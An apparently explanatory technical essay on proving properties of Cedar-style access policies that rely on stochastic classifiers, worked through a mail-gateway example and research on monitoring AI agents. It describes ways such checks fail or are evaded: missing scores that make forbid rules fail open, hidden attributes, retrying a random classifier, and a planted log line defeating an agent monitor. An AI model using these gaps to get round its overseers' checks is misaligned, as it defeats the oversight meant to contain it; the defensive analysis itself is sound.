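# Formal guarantees for access policies that call stochastic classifiers

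## Verified access policies and the classifiers they call

Authorization is the part of a computer system that determines who may do what, such as which employees may open a file, which programs may move money, or which messages may leave the company. Many organisations keep these rules in written policies, separate from the application's code. A program called a policy engine evaluates each request against the policies and allows or denies it. Because policy languages are small and restricted, it is possible to prove mathematically that, for example, no request from a suspended account will ever be allowed. Proving such properties is called formal verification.

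Some policies now contain conditions that can't be checked from user names and file owners alone. For example, a rule may release a document only if it "contains no personal data". The policy relies on a classifier to decide this, which is a model that has learned from examples to tell one kind of text from another. Classifiers make mistakes, and some are stochastic, meaning that two runs on the same text can give different answers. A proof about the policy therefore depends on a component about which nobody has proved anything, which leaves open what can still be guaranteed about the whole system.

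### How Cedar decides a request

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its makers have published its definition and their proofs about it. In *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), a request has four parts. The principal is the user or program making the request, the action is what it wants to do, the resource is what it wants to act on, and the context is a record of further facts, such as the time or the sender's network address. The application also supplies an entity store, which holds the attributes of users and resources and the groups they belong to. AWS gives a worked example for its gateway for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An attempted refund becomes a request in which the principal is "user-123", the action is the refund tool, the resource is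 the gateway, and the context holds an order number and the amount, 450. The policy then checks, among other things, that the amount is below 500.

Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids. The engine evaluates the policies that could apply to a request and keeps those whose conditions are true. It allows the request if these include at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, and otherwise denies it. A request is therefore denied when no policy's conditions are true (usually called default deny), and a single forbid policy overrides any number of permit policies.

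A mail gateway with three rules is enough to show all this, and also to show where the trouble starts. A user asks to send a document to a recipient. In Cedar the rules might look like this:

```
// Rule A: the recipient is approved
permit (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { context.recipientApproved };

// Rule B: the sender owns the document, and the
// classifier's personal-data score is below 0.5
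permit (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal &&
       context.piiScore.lessThan(decimal("0.5")) };

// Rule C: the sender's access is revoked
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { principal.revoked };
```

The gateway runs the classifier before it calls the policy engine and puts the result into the context as `piiScore`. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, but its decimal type has a `lessThan` comparison, which is all rule B needs. The engine treats the score as a number, like the refund amount.

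Error handling matters more once a policy depends on a classifier. A policy applies only if its condition evaluates to true, so Cedar ignores a policy whose condition produces an error. If the score is missing, rule B produces an error and permits nothing, which is the safe outcome. If the same check were written as a forbid rule ("forbid if the score is 0.5 or more"), the error would disable the prohibition, and another permit rule could let the document through. Cedar's validator checks policies against a declared schema of attributes and types, partly to catch such gaps before deployment.

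### What "verified" covers

The word covers several different things in Cedar's case, and the evidence for them is not equally strong.

Cutler and colleagues modeled the engine in Lean, a programming language in which a computer also checks proofs. They proved that the engine denies a request whenever any forbid policy is true or no permit policy is true. The engine saves time by skipping policies that cannot match the principal or resource, and they proved that skipping these policies never changes the decision. The order of the policies does not change the decision either, because policies have no side effects and no general loops. They also proved that a policy that passes the validator will not fail at run time because of a type mismatch or a missing attribute, as long as the data conform to the schema and the entities named in the policy and the request exist.

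These theorems hold for every set of policies, even one whose only rule permits everyone to do everything, so they can't be used to distinguish good sets from bad ones.

Also, the proofs are about a model written in Lean, while customers run a separate implementation in Rust, which is better suited to production use. The Cedar team generates random policies, entity stores and requests, runs both versions on them and compares the answers. By 2024 this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs. It provides good evidence that the Rust code and the Lean model agree, but it covers only a sample of possible inputs.

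A different tool, an SMT solver, can answer questions about a particular set of policies. It is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied. Cedar's symbolic compiler turns the policies into such a formula, leaving the principal, resource, context and entity store as unknowns. To check a property, one adds its negation to the formula and runs the solver. Any assignment of values that satisfies the combined formula describes a request that violates the property, and if there is no such assignment, no request can violate it.

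AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing application. The original rule lets people view the photos they own, along with any image file that is not private. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, one of which forbids viewing private photos. The tool compares the two versions over all possible requests and reports that the new one is less permissive, because the forbid rule stops owners from viewing their own private photos. A test suite would have caught this only if it included an owner trying to view their own private photo.

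The analysis is software, and a mistake in the translation could make it pass a bad policy as safe. In 2024 the proof that the translation was correct existed only on paper. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, moved the proof into Lean and extended it to the whole path from policy to verdict. Her example checks whether a policy denies everything, using a rule that lets any user of a teaching site take introductory computer science courses. SymCert compiles the rule to a formula and adds constraints that keep the group hierarchy free of cycles. It constrains only the finite set of entities that the policy can reach, because constraining all entities would require quantifiers, which tend to make solvers time out or return "unknown". The solver finds a course that the rule allows, but its answer also makes the category "All" an ancestor of itself, which is impossible in a real entity store. SymCert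 repairs this by clearing the ancestors of every entity outside the policy's reach, and then returns a concrete, finite request and entity store.

Two theorems support the result. Soundness means that if the analysis reports "denies everything", the policies deny every well-formed input, where well-formed means that every entity mentioned exists and the hierarchy has no cycles. Completeness means that any counterexample the analysis returns is a well-formed input that the policies allow. Torlak verified five analyses this way. They check whether a policy set denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows all that another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets never overlap. Once the framework was built (about 2,200 lines of model and nearly 22,000 of proof), verifying all five took one working day. Both theorems assume that the solver is correct.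 The production service is again a Rust version, which AWS tests daily against the Lean one.

NVIDIA is adopting Cedar in OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) says one reason is that comparing Cedar policies is decidable. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes another AWS service that applies automated reasoning to agents' actions.

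Cedar's support for formal analysis limits what its policies can express. A policy sees one request at a time, so it cannot express "no external mail after opening a confidential file". AWS built a second language, Dogwood, for conditions on an agent's history, but policies that use those conditions lose Cedar's formal analysis, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Cedar's theorems still apply in full to the mail gateway's rules, because the score enters the context as an ordinary decimal and the rules remain plain Cedar. The theorems cover every value the score could take, but they don't establish whether the score is right about the document.

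### Why some conditions are learned

A programmer can define "owner" by pointing to a field in a database, but "personal data" is harder to define. A pattern can match an email address or a card number, but it will miss a sentence about the colleague on the third floor who leaves early for dialysis, which identifies someone and discloses an illness. "Harmful" and "sensitive" are harder still. People can label examples of these things fairly well without being able to write down the rule they are following, so the usual substitute for a definition is a classifier trained on their labels. A policy condition whose yes-or-no answer comes from such a classifier is a learned predicate.

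AWS's agent gateway is the closest deployed match to the mail gateway. AWS announced in June that the gateway's authorization policies can use the results of classifiers for prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model), harmful content and sensitive information (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Outside suppliers can also provide checks. The security company Check Point offers four, including one for personal data (EconoTimes, *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, 2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a similar arrangement without Cedar. A classifier reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Ordinary permission rules apply first,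 except for allow rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the classifier.

The usual argument for putting a policy engine around an AI agent is that the model inside it can't be trusted. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* calls for treating the language model as an untrusted actor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, argues that security should rest on a small trusted core that includes the policy and the program enforcing it. A learned predicate puts a model back inside that core. The same paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended, and calls this an open research problem. A learned predicate raises this problem again for every document it classifies,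 because its label may not match what people intended.

The classifier returns a score, here a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its confidence that the document contains personal data. The threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into yes or no. The ground truth is the correct answer, which is never available to the policy engine. A miss is a request that violates the intended policy but that the engine allows because the classifier erred. The miss rate is the share of violating requests that the engine allows. A false block is a compliant request that the engine denies because the classifier erred.

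Lowering rule B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 lets through fewer documents with personal data but blocks more harmless ones. *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) reports on a hands-on trial, which found that AWS's default thresholds are 0.2 for harmful content and sensitive information and 0.4 for prompt attacks. It repeats the official advice to tune them first in a log-only mode, in which, according to AWS, the engine computes each decision without enforcing it. The choice of threshold depends on measurements and on how serious each kind of error is, not on a proof.

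Jinno also ran into the missing-score problem. AWS's classifier rules are typically forbid rules, and a failed check in a forbid rule would be dangerous under Cedar's semantics alone. When one of his rules could not find the text it was supposed to check, the gateway denied every request the rule applied to, including harmless ones. EconoTimes reports the same behaviour when Check Point's service is down. So the gateway adds its own safeguard to the language's, which somewhat reduces availability.

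### Three kinds of randomness

"The classifier is right 90 per cent of the time" could mean several things, and the guarantees that follow from them differ.

The model itself may behave randomly. Jinno sent the same violent sentence in Japanese through one gateway four times, and the gateway blocked it three times. He suspects that the score was varying around the threshold of 0.2. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* advertises "deterministic enforcement". That is accurate for the step from score to decision, because Cedar gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs. But the score is one of those inputs, and it can vary for the same text.

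If an engineer removes this effect, for example by storing the first score for each document and reusing it, the classifier will still be wrong about some documents, but consistently. Only the selection of documents that arrive remains random. The error rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the traffic, and it can change when the traffic does even if the classifier stays the same. Anthropic, for example, reports a 7 per cent miss rate on synthetic attacks and warns readers not to take it for the rate on real traffic.

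The rate itself is also uncertain, because although it is fixed for a given classifier and stream, people can only estimate it from a finite sample. Jinno's three blocks in four attempts are compatible, at the conventional 95 per cent confidence level, with a true block rate for that sentence of about 19 to 99 per cent. More trials would narrow this range but would not improve the classifier.

A little notation keeps these apart. Write the score as *f*(*x*, *u*), where *x* is the document and *u* stands for whatever chance there is inside the model. For the documents that rule B ought to stop, the classifier's miss rate is

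*m* = Pr[ *f*(*X*, *U*) < 0.5 | *X* contains personal data ].

*U* represents randomness inside the model, and *X* represents variation across inputs. The rate *m* is fixed here, and uncertainty about it comes from the random sample used to estimate it.

Two classifiers with the same miss rate *m* can let out different shares of documents when users can retry. Suppose *m* is 10 per cent for both. The first has a 10 per cent chance of missing any document it should block, independently on each attempt, while the second always misses the same tenth of those documents and always catches the rest. With one attempt per document, their miss rates are indistinguishable. But if a user resends each blocked document until it gets through, up to five attempts in all, the first classifier lets out 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, of these documents, while the second still lets out 10 per cent. The second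 may well be worse against an attacker who can choose the document, because the attacker can search for one it misses, and that document will get through every time.

### What the gateway should guarantee

The three rules boil down to one formula. Let *a* mean that the recipient is approved, *o* that the sender owns the document, *r* that the sender's access is revoked, and *s* the score. Then

allow = ¬*r* ∧ ( *a* ∨ ( *o* ∧ *s* < 0.5 ) ).

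The company that runs the gateway wants three properties from it. P1 says that revoked users never send. P2 says that only owners send to unapproved recipients. P3 says that no personal data reaches an unapproved recipient. To write the last one down takes a further symbol, *d*, for the ground truth that the document contains personal data:

- P1: allow → ¬*r*
- P2: ( allow ∧ ¬*a* ) → *o*
- P3: ( allow ∧ ¬*a* ) → ¬*d*

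Some sample requests, with invented scores, show how the classifier's answer does and does not reach the decision.

| Sender | Recipient | Personal data? | Score | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Unapproved | Yes | 0.8 | Deny | Correct |
| Owner | Unapproved | Yes | 0.3 | Allow | Miss |
| Owner | Unapproved | No | 0.6 | Deny | False block |
| Not the owner | Unapproved | Yes | 0.1 | Deny | Classifier wrong, no effect |
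| Not the owner | Approved | Yes | 0.1 | Allow | Classifier wrong, no effect |
| Owner, access revoked | Approved | No | 0.1 | Deny | Correct, by rule C |

The classifier's score affects the decision only when an owner whose access is in force writes to an unapproved recipient. In every other case, the remaining attributes determine the decision, so the gateway makes fewer mistakes than the classifier.

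The engine receives *a*, *o* and *r* directly. They could be wrong if somebody forgot to update the list of revoked users, and all three properties depend on that list being current. But the company sets the standard for whether the list is right, and a clerk can correct it. The engine has only *s* to stand in for *d*, which appears nowhere in the rules. P3, the property for which the company bought the classifier, is a claim about the world that the policy can only approximate. Which of the three properties can anyone still prove when *s* may be any number, and what weaker statement could replace one that fails?

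## Properties that hold whatever the classifier answers

The company can still prove P1 and P2, but not P3. The proofs hold for every classifier it could install, including one an attacker wrote.

The proof treats the score as a free variable, assuming nothing about its value. Cedar's analysis already does this because its symbolic compiler leaves the context, including the score, unknown. The solver looks for a violation over every value that Cedar's decimal type can hold, including negative scores and scores above 1, which no working classifier returns.

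- **P1.** A violation needs allow ∧ *r*. But allow already includes ¬*r*, so the two contradict each other for every *s*.
- **P2.** A violation needs allow ∧ ¬*a* ∧ ¬*o*. Allow requires either *a*, which ¬*a* excludes, or *o* together with a low score, which ¬*o* excludes. Again *s* makes no difference.
- **P3.** A violation needs allow ∧ ¬*a* ∧ *d*. Since *d* appears nowhere in allow, nothing stops it from being true. The solver can return *r* false, *a* false, *o* true, *d* true and *s* = 0.1, which describes an owner sending personal data to an unapproved recipient after the classifier scored the document at 0.1.

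An engineer could check P1 with one of the analyses that Torlak verified. The engineer would write a second policy set that permits exactly the requests from revoked users, then check whether the two sets overlap. The same approach works for P2. P3 takes an extra step. Requests don't include the ground truth, so the engineer has to declare a field for it that no application will fill.

The proofs of P1 and P2 hold for any number the classifier returns for a document, however training and chance produce it. They need no error rate and don't weaken as requests increase. The company can replace the model without redoing them.

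The counterexample to P3 shows only that the rules alone don't ensure the property. Torlak's completeness theorem guarantees that the policies allow the request, but it doesn't establish whether the classifier would ever score that document at 0.1. The solver would return the same counterexample even if the gateway's classifier were perfect.

Adding the assumption *d* → *s* ≥ 0.5 makes P3 provable, but that amounts to assuming that the classifier never misses an owner's document. The other option is to drop the ground truth and write the property about the score:

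P3′: ( allow ∧ ¬*a* ) → *s* < 0.5

The solver proves P3′ for every classifier. This proof is useful because it would fail if a badly written rule let owners skip the check. But P3′ is about scores, and someone who reads "verified: flagged documents never reach unapproved recipients" in a product description could easily mistake it for P3.

### How a rule's position limits the damage

Because of how Cedar combines rules, we can say in advance how much harm a learned predicate can do. Let *G* be the set of requests that satisfy at least one permit rule, and *F* the set of those that satisfy at least one forbid rule. Cedar allows the requests that are in *G* but not in *F*.

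Suppose the classifier's answer appears only in a forbid rule. Adding that rule to the policy set can add requests to *F* but can't remove any, and it leaves *G* unchanged. So whatever the classifier answers, the gateway allows a subset of what it would allow without the rule. If the company has already proved that some kind of request never gets through, the proof still holds. A bad classifier can at worst block harmless mail and fail to add the protection the company bought it for.

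In a permit rule, a wrong answer from the classifier can let through only requests that meet the rule's other conditions. Replacing the learned condition with "true" gives the worst case, because the rule then permits everything it could permit under any classifier. Under rule B, employees could then send only documents they own, except where rule C forbids it. If rule B had no ownership condition, the worst classifier would let any employee with access in force send any document to anyone. P2 would then fail, but P1 would still hold because of rule C.

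The same substitution gives an upper and a lower limit for the whole gateway. The gateway allows ¬*r* ∧ (*a* ∨ *o*) when the learned condition is replaced with "true", and ¬*r* ∧ *a* when it is replaced with "false". Neither formula contains a score, and every classifier produces decisions between the two. A "never allow" property therefore only needs checking against the wider formula, and an "always allow" property against the narrower one. For example, users with access in force can always write to approved recipients, whatever the classifier answers. If a score appears in several rules with different thresholds, it is safer to leave the whole check to the solver, which treats *s* as a single number that can't be below 0.3 and above 0.5 at once.

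The argument about forbid rules compares the policy set with and without the rule, so it doesn't cover adding a learned exception to an existing prohibition. Suppose someone changes rule C to forbid sends by revoked users "unless the classifier rates the message as urgent". The classifier's answer is still inside a forbid rule, but P1 no longer holds, because the solver can now pick a revoked user and a high urgency score as a counterexample.

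The company could also move the personal-data check from a permit rule to a forbid rule. Rules A and C stay as they are, and two new rules replace rule B:

```
// Rule B2: owners may send their own documents
permit (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

// Rule D: no high-scoring document to an unapproved recipient
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
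when { !context.recipientApproved &&
       context.piiScore.greaterThanOrEqual(decimal("0.5")) };
```

This version makes the same decisions as the original as long as every request has a score, and it handles later changes better. If a colleague adds a permit rule for the press office, for example, rule D also applies to the press office, while the condition in rule B restricts only rule B. Cedar's documentation recommends forbid rules as guardrails for this reason. This version does have a drawback when a request has no score.

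### Repeated, stale and missing scores

The proofs above use one variable *s* per request, which partly matches how Cedar works. According to Cedar's security guide, policies can't read files or use the network, so a rule can't call the classifier itself. Every rule that reads `piiScore` within a single evaluation gets the same number.

A gateway may need more than one evaluation, though. Suppose it asks Cedar whether it may send a document, which requires a score below 0.5, and then whether it may quarantine the document, which requires a score of 0.5 or more. With one score, Cedar permits exactly one of the two actions, and the solver can prove this. But if the gateway calls a stochastic classifier again for the second question, it may get 0.45 and then 0.55, so both actions are permitted, or 0.55 and then 0.45, so neither is. The proof doesn't cover this case because it uses one variable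 for both scores. The engineer can give each call its own variable in the formula, which lets the solver find the problem, or have the gateway call the classifier once and reuse the score. P1 and P2 hold either way, since they hold for any score.

Reusing an answer creates a different problem if the document changes. An employee could submit a harmless draft, wait for the gateway to store a score of 0.1, and then paste a payroll list into the same file. P3′ still holds formally, since the score in the request is below 0.5, but that score is for the earlier draft. The gateway can prevent this by storing each score under the classifier's version and a cryptographic hash of the text (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does). Likewise, if the gateway refreshes the list of revoked users every ten minutes, P1 holds only as of the last refresh.

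In the third case, no score arrives because the classifier timed out or couldn't open the file. Cedar skips a rule that produces an error, so rule D fails open. The gateway then applies only rules A, B2 and C, and owners can send anything they own to anyone. P3′ fails, but P1 and P2 still hold because a skipped rule is the same as an absent one, a case already covered by the argument about forbid rules.

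The Cedar team considered denying every request for which some rule produces an error. They decided against it, according to Cedar's documentation, because an application that worked with 100 policies might suddenly deny everything if the 101st contained a mistake. The engine reports each error alongside its decision, and the application can use that report to overrule an allow. As of version 4.11.0, skipping the rule that produced the error is the only mode in Cedar's source code, although a comment there allows for others.

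*Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023), a post on the blog One Cloud Please, works through a case with no classifier in it. One rule permits connections to all endpoints. Another forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless the context field `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application leaves the field out, rather than setting it to false, when a call comes from elsewhere. The forbid rule then produces an error, Cedar skips it, and an outsider gets in. The post's remedy is to test whether the field exists before reading it. The same change makes rule D safe:

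```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { !context.recipientApproved }
unless { context has piiScore &&
         context.piiScore.lessThan(decimal("0.5")) };
```

If the score is missing, the `has` test is false, so the exception doesn't apply and the gateway denies the request. If the schema lists the score as optional, Cedar's validator rejects rules that read it without testing for it first.

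If the schema lists the score as required, the validator accepts the original rule D, and the analysis considers only requests that have a score. Torlak's compiler does represent errors, as a special value that counts as "not satisfied", but the proof covers only requests that fit the schema, so it doesn't apply when the gateway omits a required score. If the classifier can time out, "optional" is the accurate declaration for the score.

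Rule C has the same weakness, which is more serious because P1 depends on rule C. The rule reads `principal.revoked`, and Cutler and colleagues define reading an attribute of a user who isn't in the entity store as an error. If the company deletes the records of people who leave, a former employee who can still log in has no record, so Cedar skips rule C and rule A lets the person write to any approved recipient. The proof of P1 assumed that every user in a request is in the entity store. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, a component that checks agents' tool calls with Cedar, guards against a similar failure outside the policy language by denying all calls if it can't resolve who is making them. Within Cedar, the company could forbid every send unless `principal has revoked && !principal.revoked`, because the `has` test is false for a user who isn't in the store.

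Some gateways fill in a default score instead of leaving the field out. A default of 1 is safe for both versions of the gateway, and a default of 0 lets through every document an owner sends. The effect of a default between 0 and 1 depends on the threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes experiments in which language models judged agents' actions and a refused or malformed answer counted as 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, such an answer blocks the action. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would make every such answer permit it.

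### Hiding an attribute to gain access

Failures like these are worse when the sender can cause them. A sender who wants to avoid a score could encrypt the file or make it too large for the classifier to finish in time.

Crampton and Morisset (2012) call this an attribute-hiding attack in *PTaCL*, and believed they were the first to identify it. In their example, a company's staff may read a confidential file unless they also work for its direct competitor. Someone who works for both can still read the file if they leave the competitor out of the request.

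Crampton and Morisset designed the policy language PTaCL to resist users who hide attributes to gain access. Each condition in a PTaCL policy evaluates to "matched", "not matched" or "absent", where "absent" means the request lacks the attribute. If the value is "absent", the engine works out the decision both with and without the rule and keeps both results. It allows the request only if "allow" is the only possible decision. A condition is monotonic if removing attributes from a request either leaves its value unchanged or changes it to "absent". Crampton and Morisset proved that if every condition is monotonic, removing attributes can only add to the set of possible decisions. So if "allow" is the only possible decision for a request with missing attributes, it is also the only possible decision for the full request, and the user gained nothing by hiding them.

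If the mail gateway has no score, the method would have the engine consider both a low score and a high one. If the recipient is approved, both lead to "allow", so the mail is sent. Otherwise, at least one leads to "deny", so the mail is not sent. This is the narrower of the two formulas above, ¬*r* ∧ *a*. Rule B and the repaired rule D both produce it automatically. The original rule D treats "absent" as "not matched", as does PTaCL's `opt` operator, which Crampton and Morisset single out as not monotonic.

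Hiding part of an attribute is harder to deal with, because nothing in the request looks absent. For example, a mail might have three attachments, each with its own score, and the sender might manage to suppress only the worst one. Crampton and Morisset's main theorem assumes that whoever supplies an attribute supplies all of its values or none, and they concede that partial hiding is difficult to detect in practice. They also proved a weaker result without that assumption, but it doesn't cover policies that use the standard ways of combining rules in XACML, an older and widely known policy language. They considered XACML's own treatment of missing attributes informal. The gateway can meet the all-or-none assumption by counting the attachments itself and withholding the overall score unless it has a score for each. Other work assigns probabilities to the missing values instead of treating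 them all alike.

### Policies about a history of actions

P1 to P3 each concern a single request, but many useful rules, such as a daily limit on external mail, concern a sequence of requests. Ray works out which of these rules a gate can enforce if it has to decide before each action and can't undo an action. Ray's running example is similar to the mail gateway: an assistant with email and payment tools must not send personal data to unapproved recipients, exceed a daily cap on transfers, or send anything once the user has revoked its access.

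Ray defines a policy as a set of acceptable infinite sequences of actions. A policy is a safety property if every unacceptable sequence reaches a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable. A gate is sound if it never lets a sequence reach such a point, whatever the agent proposes, and transparent if it never blocks or changes an action in an acceptable sequence. The gate's memory is a finite-state automaton with registers for data such as a user's name, and counters, including one for each recipient or other key. The gate can also query a fixed list of predicates, such as "contains personal data", and gets a yes or no for each.

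The theorem is that a deterministic gate of this kind can enforce a policy soundly and transparently exactly when the policy is a safety property that accepts at least one sequence, and an automaton of the same kind can recognise which finite sequences haven't yet violated the policy.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton and blocks any action that would take it into a bad state. For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some unacceptable sequence has no definite point of failure, so every finite initial part of it also begins some acceptable sequence. At each step the gate has the same history as it would in the acceptable sequence, so transparency requires it to allow the next action. It therefore allows the entire unacceptable sequence and isn't sound. Finally, the gate itself serves as the recogniser, since the finite sequences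 it leaves unchanged are exactly those that haven't violated the policy.

Ray's example of an unenforceable policy is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When a payment is made, the confirmation may still come, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. If no confirmation comes, the gate can't recover the money. Randomizing the gate's decisions doesn't help. A system that could hold payments until the confirmation arrived could enforce the policy.

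The theorem holds relative to the predicates' answers, which Ray takes as given and correct, with no misses or false alarms. A gate that enforces "no personal data to unapproved recipients" in this sense would enforce P3 if the classifier were always right, but with a real classifier it enforces only P3′, the version about scores. Ray says explicitly that "certified" in the paper doesn't mean that the judge has classified the content correctly.

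The proof also assumes that the gate makes the same decision whenever the history and the proposed action are the same, so each predicate must give the same answer each time. A stochastic classifier breaks this assumption unless the gateway stores its first answer and reuses it.

The most basic check to run on a policy in advance is whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for all policies if they may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so one can write a policy that runs a program one step per action and reaches its bad state only if the program halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts. The gate could still enforce such a policy, because it only needs to carry out the next step.

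The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, each rule compares a counter with a fixed number rather than with another counter, and an action that names one key affects only that key's counters. For example, with a limit of 20 external mails per user per day, the exact count no longer matters once it passes 20, so the analysis can stop counting at 21. Since users don't affect one another's counts, it can also examine a single user instead of all of them. This leaves a finite, though possibly enormous, set of situations, which a program can search using memory polynomial in the size of the policy (the complexity class PSPACE). Ray shows that policies restricted in this way can express spending caps, quotas, "log in before access" and "no sending after revocation". Daily limits also need a trusted clock to label each action with its date.

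Ray's result suggests that history-based policies can still be formally analyzed if they express only common limits of this sort, although AWS's Dogwood gives up formal analysis for such policies. Such an automaton can also treat a classifier's yes or no as another field of the action, left unconstrained like the score in the single-request proofs. The search then covers every sequence of answers the classifier could give.

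### Monitoring with scores as unexplained facts

A company can also use a monitor to check a running system against its log. The properties to check are usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic. A version called metric first-order temporal logic can also refer to particular users, documents and time limits. Macharski proposes using it for access control with machine-learning risk scores. The monitor records each score as a fact supplied from outside, without explaining or justifying it.

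For the mail gateway, a rule of this type might be

□ ∀*u*, *x*, *t*. ( sent(*u*, *x*, *t*) ∧ ¬approved(*t*) → ⧫[0, 60 s] ∃*s*. ( scored(*x*, *s*) ∧ *s* < 0.5 ) )

Here □ means "at every point in the log" and ⧫[0, 60 s] means "at some point in the last 60 seconds". Whenever user *u* sends text *x* to an unapproved recipient *t*, the log must contain a score below 0.5 for that text from the past minute. Unlike P3′, this rule excludes stale scores. A second condition could require that the log contain no score of 0.5 or more for the same text from the past day. That would stop someone from repeatedly resending a blocked document until the classifier happened to score it below 0.5, but the condition would no longer apply if they changed even a comma.

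Macharski's framework also aims to certify an upper limit on the time between detecting a threat and responding to it. It guarantees that the system applied the access rules correctly to the signals it received. If an attacker gets the model to output a falsely low risk score, the monitor enforces the rules for that score. Ray's theorem has the same limitation.

The monitor can also allow for missing or uncertain signals. *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions* (Taleb, Khoury and Hallé) replaces an uncertain event in the log with the set of events it might have been, and gives an algorithm that adapts an ordinary monitor so that its verdicts remain sound. This is much the same idea as PTaCL's sets of decisions, applied to a sequence of events.

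Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested a related division of labour. A language model labels events, for instance "invoice received" or "greeted warmly", and a temporal-logic monitor checks the pattern of labels over time. They proved the monitoring algorithm sound under certain conditions. In their experiments, small models used only as labellers matched or beat frontier models that judged the whole record. The frontier models did worse as the relevant events lay further apart and as the number of rules grew. This is a good reason to keep reasoning about history out of the model, but doing so doesn't make an individual label, such as "contains personal data", more reliable.

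How well a monitor works in practice depends heavily on what the log contains. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues ran recorded agent sessions through MonPoly, a monitor for this logic, in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They used five general rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the attacks in STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from individually harmless steps. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack an agent, they flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless sessions. Two other monitors, one of them with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. So the monitors evaluated the rules correctly, and the errors came from the rules and the data. The AgentDojo logs contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of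 a risky kind.

Kekatos and colleagues found that rules discriminated better when they used more of the record, such as where the agent had found a payee's details. But an attacker can write into some of that record, and a single planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94 to 99 per cent of the sessions it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without reducing detection or adding false alarms. For the same reason, a mail gateway that logs scores should write each score itself, together with the hash of the text, and the monitor should ignore any score that appears inside a document or a message.

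Kekatos and colleagues treat rules about the meaning of free text as outside the scope of this kind of monitoring. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that ordinary true-or-false temporal logic also can't express a bound on a false-positive rate over a moving window, because it can't count and divide. Richer logics and stream-processing languages can express such a bound, but they can calculate only with what the log contains. They can't count a classifier's misses, because a miss is a disagreement between the score and the ground truth, and the gateway never recorded the ground truth.

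## Policies written in terms of probabilities

The proofs so far depend only on whether the score is below 0.5. They don't use the fact that 0.9 stands for "probably personal data", or that a document can't be more likely to contain medical records than to contain personal data of any kind. A policy language that treats a model's output as probabilities can include these facts, which makes some further properties provable.

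### Adding up evidence

Access policies based on numerical scores are older than policies written in terms of probabilities. *Policy-Based Access Control from Numerical Evidence* (Crampton, Huth and Morisset, 2013) describes Peal, a language in which each rule attaches a fixed score to a yes-or-no condition. A policy takes the sum, minimum or maximum of the scores whose conditions hold and compares the result with a threshold.

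In their example, Alice decides whether to risk paying Bob, whom she knows from a social network. One policy adds 0.3 if the payment is small, 0.1 if they have enough mutual friends, and 0.2 if those mutual friends make up a large enough share of Bob's friends. Another policy takes the smallest value that applies from 0.1 if the payment is large, 0.2 if a friend of Alice has unfriended Bob, and 0.6 if a friend vouches for him. If none applies, the result is 1. Alice pays if both policies give results above 0.5.

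Crampton and colleagues show how to compile such a policy into ordinary logic without numbers. Here the sum exceeds 0.5 only if all three conditions hold, because any two add up to at most 0.5. The minimum exceeds 0.5 only if the payment isn't large and nobody has unfriended Bob, and vouching makes no difference to it. A solver can then find problems that are hard to see in the scores. For example, it can find that Alice will never pay anyone if she raises the threshold to 0.6, and that Bob gets his money by concealing the unfriending, which is the attribute-hiding attack again.

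Compiling a sum can take a lot of computation, because the method lists every largest set of conditions whose total stays within the threshold. With 30 equally weighted conditions and a majority vote, there are about 155 million such sets, even though counting the votes for a single request is easy.

Peal's scores are weights that the policy's author chooses, so two conditions that score 0.6 each can add up to 1.2. A probability can't exceed 1, and a solver can use this and the other laws of probability.

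### Requests that carry a distribution

Shaowei Zhu and Yunbo Zhang published PAPL, a probabilistic access policy language, in 2024. Their main example is a service for augmented-reality glasses that employees may use inside the company's buildings but not in private areas. Satellite positioning doesn't work well indoors, so a model estimates the wearer's location from the strength of nearby WiFi signals. The estimate can be precise or very vague.

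A PAPL request is a pair (*M*, *D*). *M* lists the fixed attributes, such as the user's name, the action, the resource and whether the user is an employee. *D* is a joint probability distribution over the uncertain quantities, here the three coordinates of the user's position.

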